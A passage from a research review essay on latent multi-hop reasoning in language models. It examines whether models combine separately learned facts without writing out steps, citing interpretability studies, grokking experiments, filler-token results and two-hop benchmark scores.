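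*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) addresses unwritten steps more directly. Dalton trained simple classifiers to read arithmetic carries from the internal state of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. The classifiers succeeded even at the last word of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A carry resembles the bridge entity in a two-hop question, because the answer depends on it but the question does not mention it.

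But changing the carry did not reliably change the answer. Just before the model worked out a digit, Dalton replaced its internal state with the state from a problem with the opposite carry. In 64 attempts, this never produced the answer the new carry should have given. A more refined method succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases. When Zahedi and colleagues replaced the state in questions like the one about Dallas, however, the capital usually changed to match. So there is much better evidence that models use an unwritten bridge than that they use an unwritten carry, though Dalton notes that the interventions may have targeted the wrong places.

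Dalton also found that hardly any of the four-digit and six-digit test sums appeared in the public data used to train the model after pretraining. The pretraining data may have contained some of them. Neither Dalton nor Bie and colleagues compared accuracy on common and rare numbers, so their results do not show whether newer models still have the gap that Razeghi and colleagues found.

Corpus frequency does still leave traces. In many collections of numbers, low leading digits are more common than high ones, a pattern called Benford's law:

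P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers start with 1 and less than 5% start with 9. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found a similar skew in a corpus used to pretrain the OLMo models. When models got calculations wrong, the first wrong digits were skewed even more toward low digits, as if the models had defaulted to common ones.

A model could also have learned the method but apply it to an imprecise representation of the number. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) found that models generally represent the values of numbers very precisely, but that differences in precision explain a large part of their errors in simple arithmetic. If rarer numbers are represented less precisely, a model that multiplies by a general method could still make more errors on them.

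On the third view, frequency still matters, but the frequency of the method matters more than the frequency of the names or numbers. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) tested the effect of frequency in a controlled experiment, inserting artificial tasks into OLMo's pretraining data at chosen frequencies and training models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. Larger models learned tasks that appeared too rarely for smaller ones to pick up. A procedure, like a fact, can therefore be too rare for a given model to learn.

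### Text that teaches a model to use its context

Some procedures work on whatever is in the prompt. A model can often learn a new task from a few examples, or use a name it has never seen, without any change to its weights. Researchers have identified features of training text that produce this ability, and none of them requires two particular facts to appear together.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small models on sequences of labeled handwritten characters. The models learned to read labels from the sequence when several copies of the same character appeared close together and when there were many different characters, most of them rare. Without these features, the models memorized a fixed label for each character. They also used the context more often when a character's label could vary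 between sequences.

Natural text has similar features. A character in a novel may appear on every page of that book and nowhere else. The model cannot have learned about this character in advance, so the best way to predict what comes next is to use the earlier text.

*Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) linked language models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt to another feature of the training data: parallel structures. These are pairs of phrases in the same context that follow a similar template, such as two entries in a list of countries and capitals. The researchers found them by testing whether training a model on one phrase made it better at predicting the other. Removing these structures from the training data reduced models' accuracy at learning from examples in the prompt by 51%, compared with 2% for removing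 text at random. The drop remained when the researchers excluded simple repetitions of the same words.

Two phrases that follow the same pattern in the same context are a form of co-occurrence, even though the names in them can be different every time. A list that pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo gives a model practice at continuing any such list. A count of documents that mention both France and Tokyo would not measure this practice.

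Cohen and colleagues more recently trained a model on anonymized names, and it used text in the prompt better than an ordinary model did, which fits these findings. Its labels for people changed from one document to the next, much as the labels did in the work of Chan and colleagues. The experiment did not directly test the same features, so it supports the general idea rather than replicating the findings.

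These experiments all tested whether models could copy a pattern or find a stated fact. Combining two facts from the prompt is harder, because the model has to find the first one and use it to find the second.

### Two birth years in a prompt

The birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models* isolates this skill. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu pretrained models with 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters from scratch, most of them on a trillion tokens of high-quality web text. The prompt gives three people's birth years in statements such as "Ann was born in 1987". It then matches each of three more people to one of the first three, as in "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model has to complete a sentence about Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

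The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%. All the smaller models and the 8-billion-parameter models with other designs scored within five points of random guessing. When Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text into the prompt, the transformers lost most of their advantage.

A score of 50% on 1,000 questions is too high to be luck, but it is still poor. A model would score 50% if it solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5), or if it ruled out one wrong year on each question and guessed between the other two.

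The models had no trouble with the individual facts. When the prompt stated a person's birth year, every model gave it correctly at least 99% of the time without background text, and the transformers did almost as well with 500 extra tokens. Neither rewording the question nor including three worked examples helped. Examples can show a model which task to perform, but these did not give it a method it lacked, which suggests a limit to what models can learn from the prompt.

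Missing co-occurrence in the training data cannot explain this failure, because both facts were in the prompt and the pairings were random. The models could find each fact but had not learned how to combine them. This supports the third view's claim that a model needs a general procedure as well as the facts, but it counts against the stronger claim that ordinary pretraining reliably teaches that procedure. The largest models barely learned the simplest case, even though a trillion tokens of web text contain an enormous number of passages that relate one statement to another.

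Suitable training text can apparently make up for a model's small size. In earlier experiments with synthetic data, Allen-Zhu found that a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters could learn to follow several links in a prompt almost perfectly. Its training data contained many examples of this skill, so it may have learned something narrower than a general way of combining facts. Still, the result shows that the 8-billion-parameter transformers did not fail for lack of capacity.

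Allen-Zhu therefore advises developers to include examples of in-context reasoning early in pretraining. He recommends adding simple two-hop examples well before the model has trained on a trillion tokens, so that it prepares for reasoning while it is still acquiring knowledge. Many developers save such material for later stages, which he thinks may be too late. In one of his earlier studies, a model pretrained only on error-free maths solutions could not learn to correct errors afterwards unless the extra training lasted about as long as pretraining.

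The birth-year experiments do not test this advice, because all the models were trained on the same data. A direct test would add two-hop examples at different points in pretraining and compare the results. Each 8-billion-parameter run would cost roughly $100,000.

Other models do much better without writing out their reasoning. Llama 3 8B scored above chance in the test by Balesni and colleagues when both facts were in the prompt. Its close relative Llama 3.1 8B has the same shape as Allen-Zhu's standard 8-billion-parameter transformer but was trained on about 15 times as many tokens, so training on more text may be enough to produce this ability. The much larger models that Detkov and colleagues tested answered every two-hop question when the prompt supplied the facts. But their developers had trained them further after pretraining, so it is unclear whether they learned the method during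 pretraining or afterward.

Even a method that works reliably on facts in the prompt does not fully carry over to facts in memory. Those same large models often failed to combine two facts from memory, even though they knew both and had a working procedure for combining them.

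## Why facts learned apart often fail to join

The three views suggest different reasons why a model may know two facts but fail to combine them from memory. If facts must appear together in training before a model can combine them, the failure comes from the data, and training on text that combines the facts should correct it. If a model can combine well-learned facts without such text, something inside the model must cause the failure, perhaps the fixed order of a transformer's layers. If models rely on general procedures, practice at combining some facts should help them combine others.

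### One question, layer by layer

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced questions such as "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" through six open models. Here the head entity is the song, the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude some shortcuts, they dropped a question if the model gave the same answer to "The spouse of *Imagine* is" or "The spouse of the performer is".

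Every layer of a transformer updates the vector that represents each word of the prompt. Attention first brings in information from earlier words, and then a second component, the MLP, adds information related to what the vector already contains. Models seem to store many of their facts in the MLPs. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result that appears at layer 20 can affect layer 21 but not layer 10.

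Biran and colleagues read the vectors with Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector into another prompt and has the model describe what it represents. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, they first detected the bridge at the word "*Imagine*", on average at layer 9 of 32. Information about the bridge reached the last word of the prompt at around layer 10, and the answer became detectable there at around layer 14. These averages include only the cases where Patchscopes detected the bridge (46%) or the answer (74%).

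When the same model could recall both facts but answered the combined question wrongly, the bridge appeared as often as when the model answered correctly, but about three layers later. The model had often completed the first hop and then failed at the second. Biran and colleagues suspect that the bridge appears too late, at layers that no longer contain the fact needed for the second hop. In two of the six models, however, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes.

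They tested their suspicion by giving the model more layers in which to use the bridge. They recorded a vector at one layer, ran the prompt again and inserted the vector at an earlier layer, a method they call back-patching. This corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the word. The test was generous, because a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of layers, and a question counted as corrected if any pair worked. Still, the result suggests that the missing knowledge was often present in the earlier layers, where the model could no longer reach it.

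Models may not work through longer questions in this order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to questions with up to four hops. On two-hop questions, the bridge again appeared before the answer. On four-hop questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer appeared at the last word around layer 4, before the first of the three bridges appeared at the head entity around layer 6. The answer still appeared first after the researchers filtered out unreliable readings from the early layers.

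Liu and colleagues propose that a question's wording leads a model to recall several likely entities at once in its early layers, and that attention in deeper layers then selects the answer. On this account, a model takes a shortcut when it relies directly on the early recall. They found that disturbing early layers at the end of the prompt strongly affected the answers of GPT-J, an older model, but affected Llama's much less. A sequence of hops is therefore a good description of how models answer two-hop questions, but correct answers to longer questions may depend more on association.

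### Facts stored in the wrong order

If a model stores the first fact in a later layer than the second, it cannot use them in sequence. Balesni and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole problem. Suppose each fact sits in one of 32 layers, chosen at random. The probability that the first fact comes before the second is

½ × (1 − 1/32) ≈ 48%

If the order of the layers where facts are stored were the only obstacle, models should answer roughly half of all two-hop questions, and more if some facts were stored in more than one layer. But they scored at chance on questions about invented couples such as Russ and Hay.

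This calculation assumes that models spread facts evenly over their layers. If training puts most facts in the same few layers, far fewer than half of the pairs will be in a usable order. Balesni and colleagues therefore also forced the facts into a usable order. They taught Llama 3 8B who was married to whom by training only the first 12 or so layers, then taught it the birthplaces by training only the next 12. After that, they trained all the layers on two-hop questions about other couples. They repeated the sequence once so that the model would not forget what it had learned in the earlier stages.

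The model still failed. It assigned the right cities slightly more probability than before, but hardly more than chance. Training in stages also weakened its recall of single facts, which partly confounds the test. Even so, if the only problem had been that the model stored its facts in the wrong order, it should have improved a great deal.

### The bridge as output and as input

Balesni and colleagues suggest another explanation. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce a vector that makes it write "Hay". When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from the vector it forms on reading "Hay". Training on the separate facts doesn't require these vectors to be alike. Answering a two-hop question requires using the output of one lookup as the input to the next, so the second lookup may fail if the vectors differ. A chain of thought avoids the problem because the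 model writes "Hay" and then reads it.

They tried to correct this with an extra training objective, applied at layer 10 at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "Russ's spouse". One version rewarded vectors that would make the model write "Hay". The other rewarded vectors similar to the one that represents "Hay" as an input. Neither helped with two-hop questions about new couples. The model learned to produce the right vectors for the couples in its training questions but not for those in the test, so the experiment did not show what would happen if the bridge were in the right form.

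Zhang and Chen tested this directly in small models trained on artificial sentences. The sentences described two separate groups of 500 entities, and only entities in one group appeared in composed sentences. The models ran the same four layers twice, once for each hop. Between the two passes, the best design converted its prediction of the bridge into the vector it uses when it reads the bridge's name. This design was trained only to predict answers, and it got about 99% of two-hop questions right for the group that never appeared in composed sentences.

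The researchers then passed on the bridge as an ordinary internal vector, without converting it. Accuracy on that group never rose above about 3%, although the vector still predicted the right bridge at least 99.9% of the time. Accuracy on the other group stayed above 90%. This is strong evidence that a model can have the right bridge at the right moment and still fail because of the bridge's form, though it comes from a special design and a language with a single sentence pattern.

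Adding training examples that map each bridge to itself, as if the text included "Hay is Hay", may be a simpler way to align the two forms. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) tried this in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. Without any composed examples, small transformers answered nearly all two-hop questions in the simplest setting, where each head entity led to only one bridge. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified version of the task, two-hop inference fails without the examples that map bridges to themselves.

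But the models in the simplest setting probably didn't follow two steps. Lin and colleagues explain why with a model that just adds up a score from each word in the question:

score(answer) = W(head, answer) + W(relation 1, answer) + W(relation 2, answer)

The relations mainly determine the type of answer, such as a city, so the head has to give the right one a higher score. Training gives "Hay" high scores for both "Hay" and "Showing", the city where Hay was born, and gives "Russ" a high score for "Hay". Gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to find solutions that reuse the same pattern, so "Russ" also gets a higher score for "Showing". This directly links two names that never appeared together in a training example.

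This makes it harder to rule out shortcuts by searching documents. Even if a search shows that no document taught a model to associate the head with the answer, the model may still have that association. Lin and colleagues also found direct links between head and answer when fine-tuned language models answered two-hop questions correctly. Such a link might account for some of the correct answers about the creator of Nadia's favourite language.

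The effect weakens as the task gets harder. Accuracy fell steadily as Lin and colleagues increased the number of bridges per head from one to nine, and Venuto and Venuto found that such examples had no effect in their more complex setting. Lin and colleagues also note that ordinary pretraining already gives models practice at copying and restating words. Balesni and colleagues chose names that are single tokens in Llama's vocabulary, so the model must have read and written "Hay" many times before. A missing link between "Hay" as read and "Hay" as written is therefore unlikely to explain Llama's failure with the invented couples.

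### Why a transformer needs two copies

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) traced the same kind of failure to the number of copies a model stores of each fact. The team trained small eight-layer transformers on facts about 2,000 invented entities, and on statements built by combining facts from 95% of the set. A model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps but could answer at most 9% of new questions that combined the same facts. With about 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

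Wang and colleagues changed the trained model's internal vectors and observed the effect on the answer. They found that the model used its lower five layers to identify the bridge and its upper layers to look up the second fact. It therefore needed a copy of the first fact in the lower layers and of the second in the upper layers. Since any fact might come first in one question and second in another, the model had to store many facts twice.

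The proposed explanation for grokking is that storing two copies of each fact takes less room than memorizing every composed answer. If training contains N single facts and φ composed statements for each, memorizing everything means storing N + φN items, while looking up facts in two steps means storing at most 2N. When φ is 9, that is 10N against 2N. A model memorizes first because that is quicker, but continued training gradually favours the more compact solution. As this account predicts, models learned to combine facts sooner when φ was higher. When φ was 18, they learned to do so almost as fast as they fitted the training data.

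The same account explains why the model never combined the facts that appeared only by themselves, even after two million training steps. Nothing in training pushed the model to store a second copy of those facts in its upper layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could also be why Yang and colleagues found much stronger evidence for the first hop than for the second in ordinary language models.

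The transformers' results on a second task, comparison, support the idea that the layers are the obstacle. The transformers could compare the attributes of two entities even if those facts had never appeared in a comparison during training. Comparing also requires two lookups, but neither depends on the other, so both can use the same layers and the same copy of the facts.

He, Zhang and colleagues found in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* that transformers that share weights between layers used identical paths to answer familiar kinds of two-hop question before and after grokking. These models have a different design, but the result suggests that long training does not always replace one way of answering with another.

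Johnston and colleagues arrived at the idea of double storage by measuring how much their models could hold, but they couldn't confirm it by looking inside the models. Classifiers trained to find the bridge did no better in models that could combine facts than in models that had memorized their answers. Their case therefore rests on the capacity estimates and on which new questions the models could answer.

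They also found that composed text can push a model towards memorization. In one set of runs, each person had four relationships instead of 17, and training still contained ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question. Each two-hop answer then came up more often than each single fact, so memorizing the two-hop answers was the fastest way to reduce errors. The smallest models filled their capacity with those answers, leaving no room for the single facts. They could not answer any new two-hop question, even though combining facts would have taken less capacity.

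If the need for two copies is the problem, a transformer that uses the same layers twice should avoid it. Such looped models do better and have less to learn from composed text, but they still need enough of it in training. Zhang and Chen report that earlier researchers got looped models to combine isolated facts when training contained about 7 to 13 composed statements per fact. With two or four per fact, Zhang and Chen's own plain looped model answered almost none of the questions that required combining isolated facts.

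### Practice as a second hop

In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, a model could use a fact as a second hop only after training on examples that used it in that position. The more often a fact appeared as a second hop in training, the sooner the model answered new questions that needed it there.

A model trained only on two-hop questions and their answers, without any single-fact sentences, still learned to answer new combinations of the same facts, though more slowly. Whether a model can answer a one-hop question about a fact is therefore a poor guide to whether it can use that fact in a longer inference. This is a further weakness of latent composability as a measure.

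Ye and colleagues looked for the reason in their models' internal vectors. Early in training, before the model could combine facts, they could already read the right bridge from these vectors in 92% of cases. Later, as the model learned to combine facts, the vectors for the same bridge became more similar. Suppose the bridge is Ann, who is both Bob's mother and Carl's sister. At first, a researcher may be able to read "Ann" from the vectors for both "Bob's mother" and "Carl's sister", even though the vectors otherwise have little in common. Once the vectors become alike, anything the upper layers have learned to do with one also works with the other.

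This would explain why first hops are easier. Once the upper layers can look up Ann's boss, a new fact that leads to Ann only has to produce a vector similar to those that already trigger the lookup. But if the upper layers were never trained to look up Ann's boss, no vector will retrieve it from them. The account also links the form of the bridge to the need for a second copy, because practising a fact as a second hop stores it in the upper layers and trains them to retrieve it from the kind of vector that a first hop produces.

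Venuto and Venuto's experiment with placeholders showed that the practice need not be a real composed question. When they moved only some of the isolated facts into the second position, the model succeeded only partly. They think the shared format let the model treat these facts like the ones it had already learned to combine. This is the best evidence that changing the data can fix the failure in a standard transformer, though the data must still include some composed examples.

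Most of these controlled experiments train a model to predict only the answer, whereas real pretraining trains it to predict every word. When Zhang and Chen switched their best design to ordinary next-word training, its accuracy on isolated facts rose to 78% on average and then fell to 49% by the end. With answer-only training, it had stayed at about 99%.

The model lost the ability to use the bridge, although it still answered every one-hop question correctly and, in nearly all runs, still found the right bridge for at least 86% of the two-hop questions. The researchers traced the loss to training the model to predict the words before the answer in composed sentences, such as the name of the second relation. In a variant with idealized prediction targets, removing those predictions kept accuracy at 99% or higher. The same sentences that teach a model to combine facts may therefore also weaken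 that ability. Zhang and Chen do not know how this happens, or whether it happens in large language models.

### Longer chains

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small transformers from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The models could learn to answer all three kinds without a chain of thought, but the amount of training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. The researchers give a theoretical reason why the extra layers are necessary. Training on easier questions first reduced the data requirement but did not eliminate it.

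If every entity has 20 facts that lead to other entities, as in the data Wang and colleagues used, then each entity starts 400 two-hop chains, 8,000 three-hop chains and 160,000 four-hop chains. If a model had to be trained on a fixed share of these chains, it would need 20 times as much data for each extra hop. Adding layers is easy by comparison, so a shortage of suitable text may limit long latent inferences more than the model's depth does.

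These results come from models that learned only from the test data. A large language model has already been trained on years of human writing, and may have learned parts of the procedure from text about unrelated subjects.

### How one real fact can help

*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) proposes an explanation of how pretraining helps a language model draw inferences from facts it learns in fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the sentence "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model can correctly say that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. The only new fact it has learned is where John Doe lives, and the rest of the inference uses knowledge it already had.

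Feng and colleagues describe three kinds of component involved in using a new fact. Some store the fact as changes to their weights. Upstream components send these the right query, and downstream components process what they return. Feng and colleagues call this an extractive structure and argue that models learn such structures during pretraining. In the Tokyo example, the model would already have a downstream component that maps a city to its language. Fine-tuning only has to connect John Doe to Tokyo in a form that this component can use.

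The same account fits Nadia and Scala. If facts about Scala had already appeared as second hops in ordinary text, the upper layers could retrieve them, and fine-tuning would only have to connect Nadia to Scala. Facts about the invented couples, and about the synthetic people whom Karmim and colleagues left out of composed statements, had not appeared as second hops in training.

Practice as a second hop therefore best fits both the success with one real fact and the failure for people left out of composed text. Wrong storage order fits neither result well, since it predicts success about half the time in both cases. Double storage fits both if the upper layers acquire their copy through such practice. But Johnston and colleagues found that the first fact also needs practice in its position, which conflicts with the result for Nadia, whose preference appeared only by itself. Perhaps large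 pretrained models already produce similar vectors for the same bridge, while very small models trained from scratch have to learn to do so for every fact.

The model failed most of the two-hop questions about Nadia and the other fictional people even when it knew the real fact. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support further inferences, from inert facts, which a model can only recall. It found that facts that were easy to read from the model with a linear method before fine-tuning were more likely to support new inferences afterwards. Linear readability predicted generalization better than recall did, even after the researchers accounted for how often the subject appeared. The inferences were statistical guesses rather than answers to two-hop questions, but the result also suggests that frequent mention and correct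 recall are not enough to make a fact usable.

Real facts may help because the bridge is familiar, and not because the model has practised combining the second fact with others. To test this, researchers could teach a model false mascots for real programming languages, for example that Scala's is a heron, and then ask for the mascot of Nadia's favourite language. For half of the languages, training would only state the mascot by itself. For the other half, it would also include composed questions about the mascots of other fictional people's favourite languages, but never Nadia's.

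If a familiar bridge is enough, the model should answer equally well for both halves. If the second fact needs practice, the model should succeed only for the languages whose mascots appeared in composed questions. The result is hard to predict. Feng and colleagues found that models can learn facts in both early and late layers and that this leads to different forms of generalization, so a new fact learned in the late layers might work as a second hop without practice.

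The researchers could test for that with a third group of languages, teaching their mascots by training only the later layers, without any composed questions. Success would mean that where the fact is stored matters and that practice is just the usual way of getting it there. Balesni and colleagues' attempt to control storage order does not settle this, because their bridges were invented people about whom the model had learned nothing else.

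## Whether more capable models depend less on co-occurrence

Most of the controlled experiments used small models, so their results may not apply to large ones. If a model can combine facts only when they appeared together in its training text, making it larger should help it recall single facts but not combine facts that appeared separately. Karmim and colleagues expect this, and their larger models did no better than their smallest. If models can instead learn to combine facts, unfamiliar combinations should become easier as models improve, and facts that appeared together should lose some of their advantage.

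Accuracy has risen a lot since 2024, when the best models scored below 9% on the questions Yang and colleagues filtered for shared documents. It is much harder to tell whether co-occurrence now matters less.

### Questions that meet at a number

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few documents are likely to connect Tesla with radon.

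Greenblatt built the questions from templates. The innermost part gives a whole number, such as someone's age at death, an element's atomic number or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives. The next part uses that number to pick out something else, such as the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus that number. Longer questions then ask for the state's motto or the winner's year of birth.

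Greenblatt chose templates with so many possible answers that always guessing the most common one would score below 5%. The numbers in the middle of the chain varied just as widely. To make memorization unlikely, Greenblatt joined facts from unrelated subjects and avoided descriptions so familiar that they work like names. For example, "the 17th US president" is nearly another name for Andrew Johnson, so asking for that president's birthday is closer to a one-hop question.

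Models had to answer immediately, and a reply that began with anything other than the answer or a stock opening such as "Answer:" counted as wrong. When Claude Opus 4.5 could reason first, it answered 96.8% of the questions correctly. It also got 99.7% of the single steps right, so the questions were sound.

| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
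| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Progress was also uneven, since Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

Missing facts can't account for GPT-4's low score. If GPT-4 failed only when it couldn't recall one of the two facts it needed, a score of 9.7% would mean that it could recall just 31% of the facts (0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 0.097). It could surely recall a far larger share of the facts about chemical elements and Nobel laureates.

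The Gemini result needs some caution because users can't turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt tried to prevent it by writing the start of each reply and giving the model 20 solved examples, and marked a reply wrong if any reasoning came back with it. However, the service that passed on the replies may sometimes have withheld reasoning that took place. Greenblatt estimated a bit under a 10% chance that this greatly inflated the score. The near-chance score on four-hop questions is reassuring, because a model that was writing out its steps in hidden reasoning should have managed some of those too.

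The questions also cover a narrow range of subjects, mostly elements, US states, ages and prizes. Greenblatt did not search a training corpus for documents that mention both a question's starting point and its answer. An almanac or a long list of trivia could easily mention both rubidium (element 37) and the winner of the 1937 literature prize, even though it is hard to imagine a document that connects them.

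### Adding facts and chaining them

Some of Greenblatt's other questions make co-occurrence an even less likely explanation. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. One of Gao's test questions required adding uranium's atomic number to the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

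That question had been public for three years, so people may well have posted the answer, and such a post would be joint exposure. Greenblatt therefore wrote a set of similar questions. When each question was repeated five times, Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of them correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 89.0% correctly with help described below. Hardly any of these sums can have appeared in a training document, so the models must have worked them out, as they do when adding very long numbers.

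When the questions asked instead for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, accuracy fell to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and 36.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Both models know the periodic table, so the extra fact is easy. But while a model can look up the two numbers in parallel, it must add them before it can look up the element. Wang and colleagues found the same difference in small transformers, which could compare facts they had learned separately but could not chain them. Co-occurrence does not explain the drop well, because the sums were almost as unlikely to appear in any document as the corresponding elements.

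Opus 4.5 handled chains of facts much better when it didn't have to recall the facts from memory. Greenblatt put tables in the prompt listing every possible fact for each hop, and repeated both the question and the tables. The model then correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The task needs only text matching, but the result shows that the model can carry out several steps in order without writing them down.

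### Filler tokens

The scores in the table for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 depend on filler tokens, which Greenblatt placed between the question and the answer. These tokens, the numbers from 1 to 300, contain nothing useful, but a transformer runs every token through all its layers. At each one, it can therefore use information from the question to compute something for later tokens to use.

Adding filler raised the share of two-hop questions that Gemini 3 Pro answered from 46% to 60%, and the share of three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. For Opus 4, the shares rose from 17% to 31% and from 5% to 7%. Repeating the question several times helped about as much.

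Replacing the chain of thought with dots had not helped earlier commercial models. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined how two newer large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, use such filler tokens. In one task, the models had to recall two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them. The logit lens showed the first number at the early filler tokens, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

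Brauer and colleagues also took questions that added a number to a single recalled fact, and copied DeepSeek V3's stored state at the filler tokens from one question into another. The answer to the question they copied from rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. So the model uses what it computes over the filler tokens, but doesn't depend on it completely.

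Filler is relevant to the disagreement because it changes a model's accuracy without changing its training. If Gemini 3 Pro answers a question correctly with filler and wrongly without it, it needed more computation, not another training document. DeepSeek V3's largest gain from filler, from 31% to 61%, came on systems of equations whose values were all in the prompt, where no association between names could help. On other questions, a defender of the hard limit could argue that filler only gives the model more chances to retrieve a weak association between what the question mentions and its answer, and that may be true of some of them.

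Not every large model benefits. Qwen 3, with 480 billion parameters, improved only from 43% to 47% on two-hop questions about the letters in a name, and did not improve on addition.

### Results from later in 2026

Models have also improved at many tasks other than puzzles about elements. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of tasks without a chain of thought. They measured each model by how long a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5 reached about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019, although the uncertainty range for the doubling time is 167 to 691 days. Some of the tasks test recall, and Ward and colleagues accept that their measure tracks reasoning imperfectly. AISI reported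 in December 2026 that the newest models solve considerably harder problems without writing out their reasoning than earlier models did.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow much longer chains than earlier models could. The table gives results for four versions of one newly written question. In the shortest, the model has to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. The other versions replace Belgrade's name with a description of it as the last national capital down the Danube, and then replace the Danube's name with a description based on a city on its banks. Each model answered each version 20 or 50 times without reasoning tokens.

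| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's city of birth | 20% | 0% |

This is only one question, chosen because it was instructive. Its last step required Astra to recall that Einstein was born in Ulm, which cut accuracy from 62% to 20% even though his birthplace is among the best-documented facts about him. The model had presumably learned the fact but didn't have enough capacity left to use it.

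Size alone doesn't remove this kind of limit. Detkov and colleagues ran their random-network test on 15 open models with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, and accuracy collapsed at two hops in all of them. The points in those networks had random two-letter labels, so the collapse can't be explained by a lack of training documents in which certain names appeared together.

### What else grows with a model

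A better score on two-hop questions does not by itself show that a model depends less on co-occurrence, because developers rarely change only one thing between models. Newer models usually train on more text, and more text contains more pairs. Suppose that two names share a document about once in every 5 trillion tokens. Then the chance that a corpus contains at least one such document is

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−tokens / 5 trillion)

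That is 18% for a corpus of 1 trillion tokens and 95% for one of 15 trillion. A large model's training data may therefore include a pair that was missing from a small model's, so the large model could do better even if joint exposure were strictly necessary.

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. A worked solution to a two-hop question puts the head, bridge and answer in a single document. A question followed directly by its answer is a composed statement without the bridge, and statements of that kind raised accuracy most in the experiments with synthetic people. Yang and colleagues doubted that 2024 models had trained on such text because the models scored so low, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a model that scores 60%.

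Architecture is another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues looped a small transformer so that it reused the same layers, and it became able to use isolated facts as second hops, though training had never combined those facts with others. They also greatly improved an ordinary model's accuracy on such facts by training only its upper layers on them, in the form of internal vectors, with no further two-hop examples. Both results are evidence against a hard limit set by the data.

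GPT-6 Astra may be a looped model. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, discusses rumours that it is, and draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites a press report saying so. If so, some of its advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol may come from having several chances to look up a fact, and that part of the advantage would be weak evidence of what larger models learn from text.

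OpenAI found that models that predict text better also tend to reason better without writing out their steps, but this finding doesn't separate the possible causes. It measured prediction by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. More parameters, more text and better text can all lower perplexity, and some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning. A model with low perplexity may be better at combining facts, or it may have read more documents that had already combined them.

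### Separating size from exposure

One of Greenblatt's side results comes close to testing whether more capable models depend less on co-occurrence. Greenblatt made a second set of two-hop questions from facts that seemed more prominent, using only elements and US states. Accuracy on this set was higher than on the first for the weaker model, Opus 4 (52%, up from 31%), but lower for the stronger one, Gemini 3 Pro (53%, down from 60%). Taken at face value, this is what we would expect if better models depended less on how often the material appeared in training.

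This result is probably weak evidence, and Greenblatt doesn't put much weight on it either. The new set changed the solved examples in the prompt as well as the questions. It also left out award winners, whom Gemini may just be unusually good at remembering. Greenblatt rated the prominence of single facts by judgement, and nobody counted how often the two items linked by each question appeared together.

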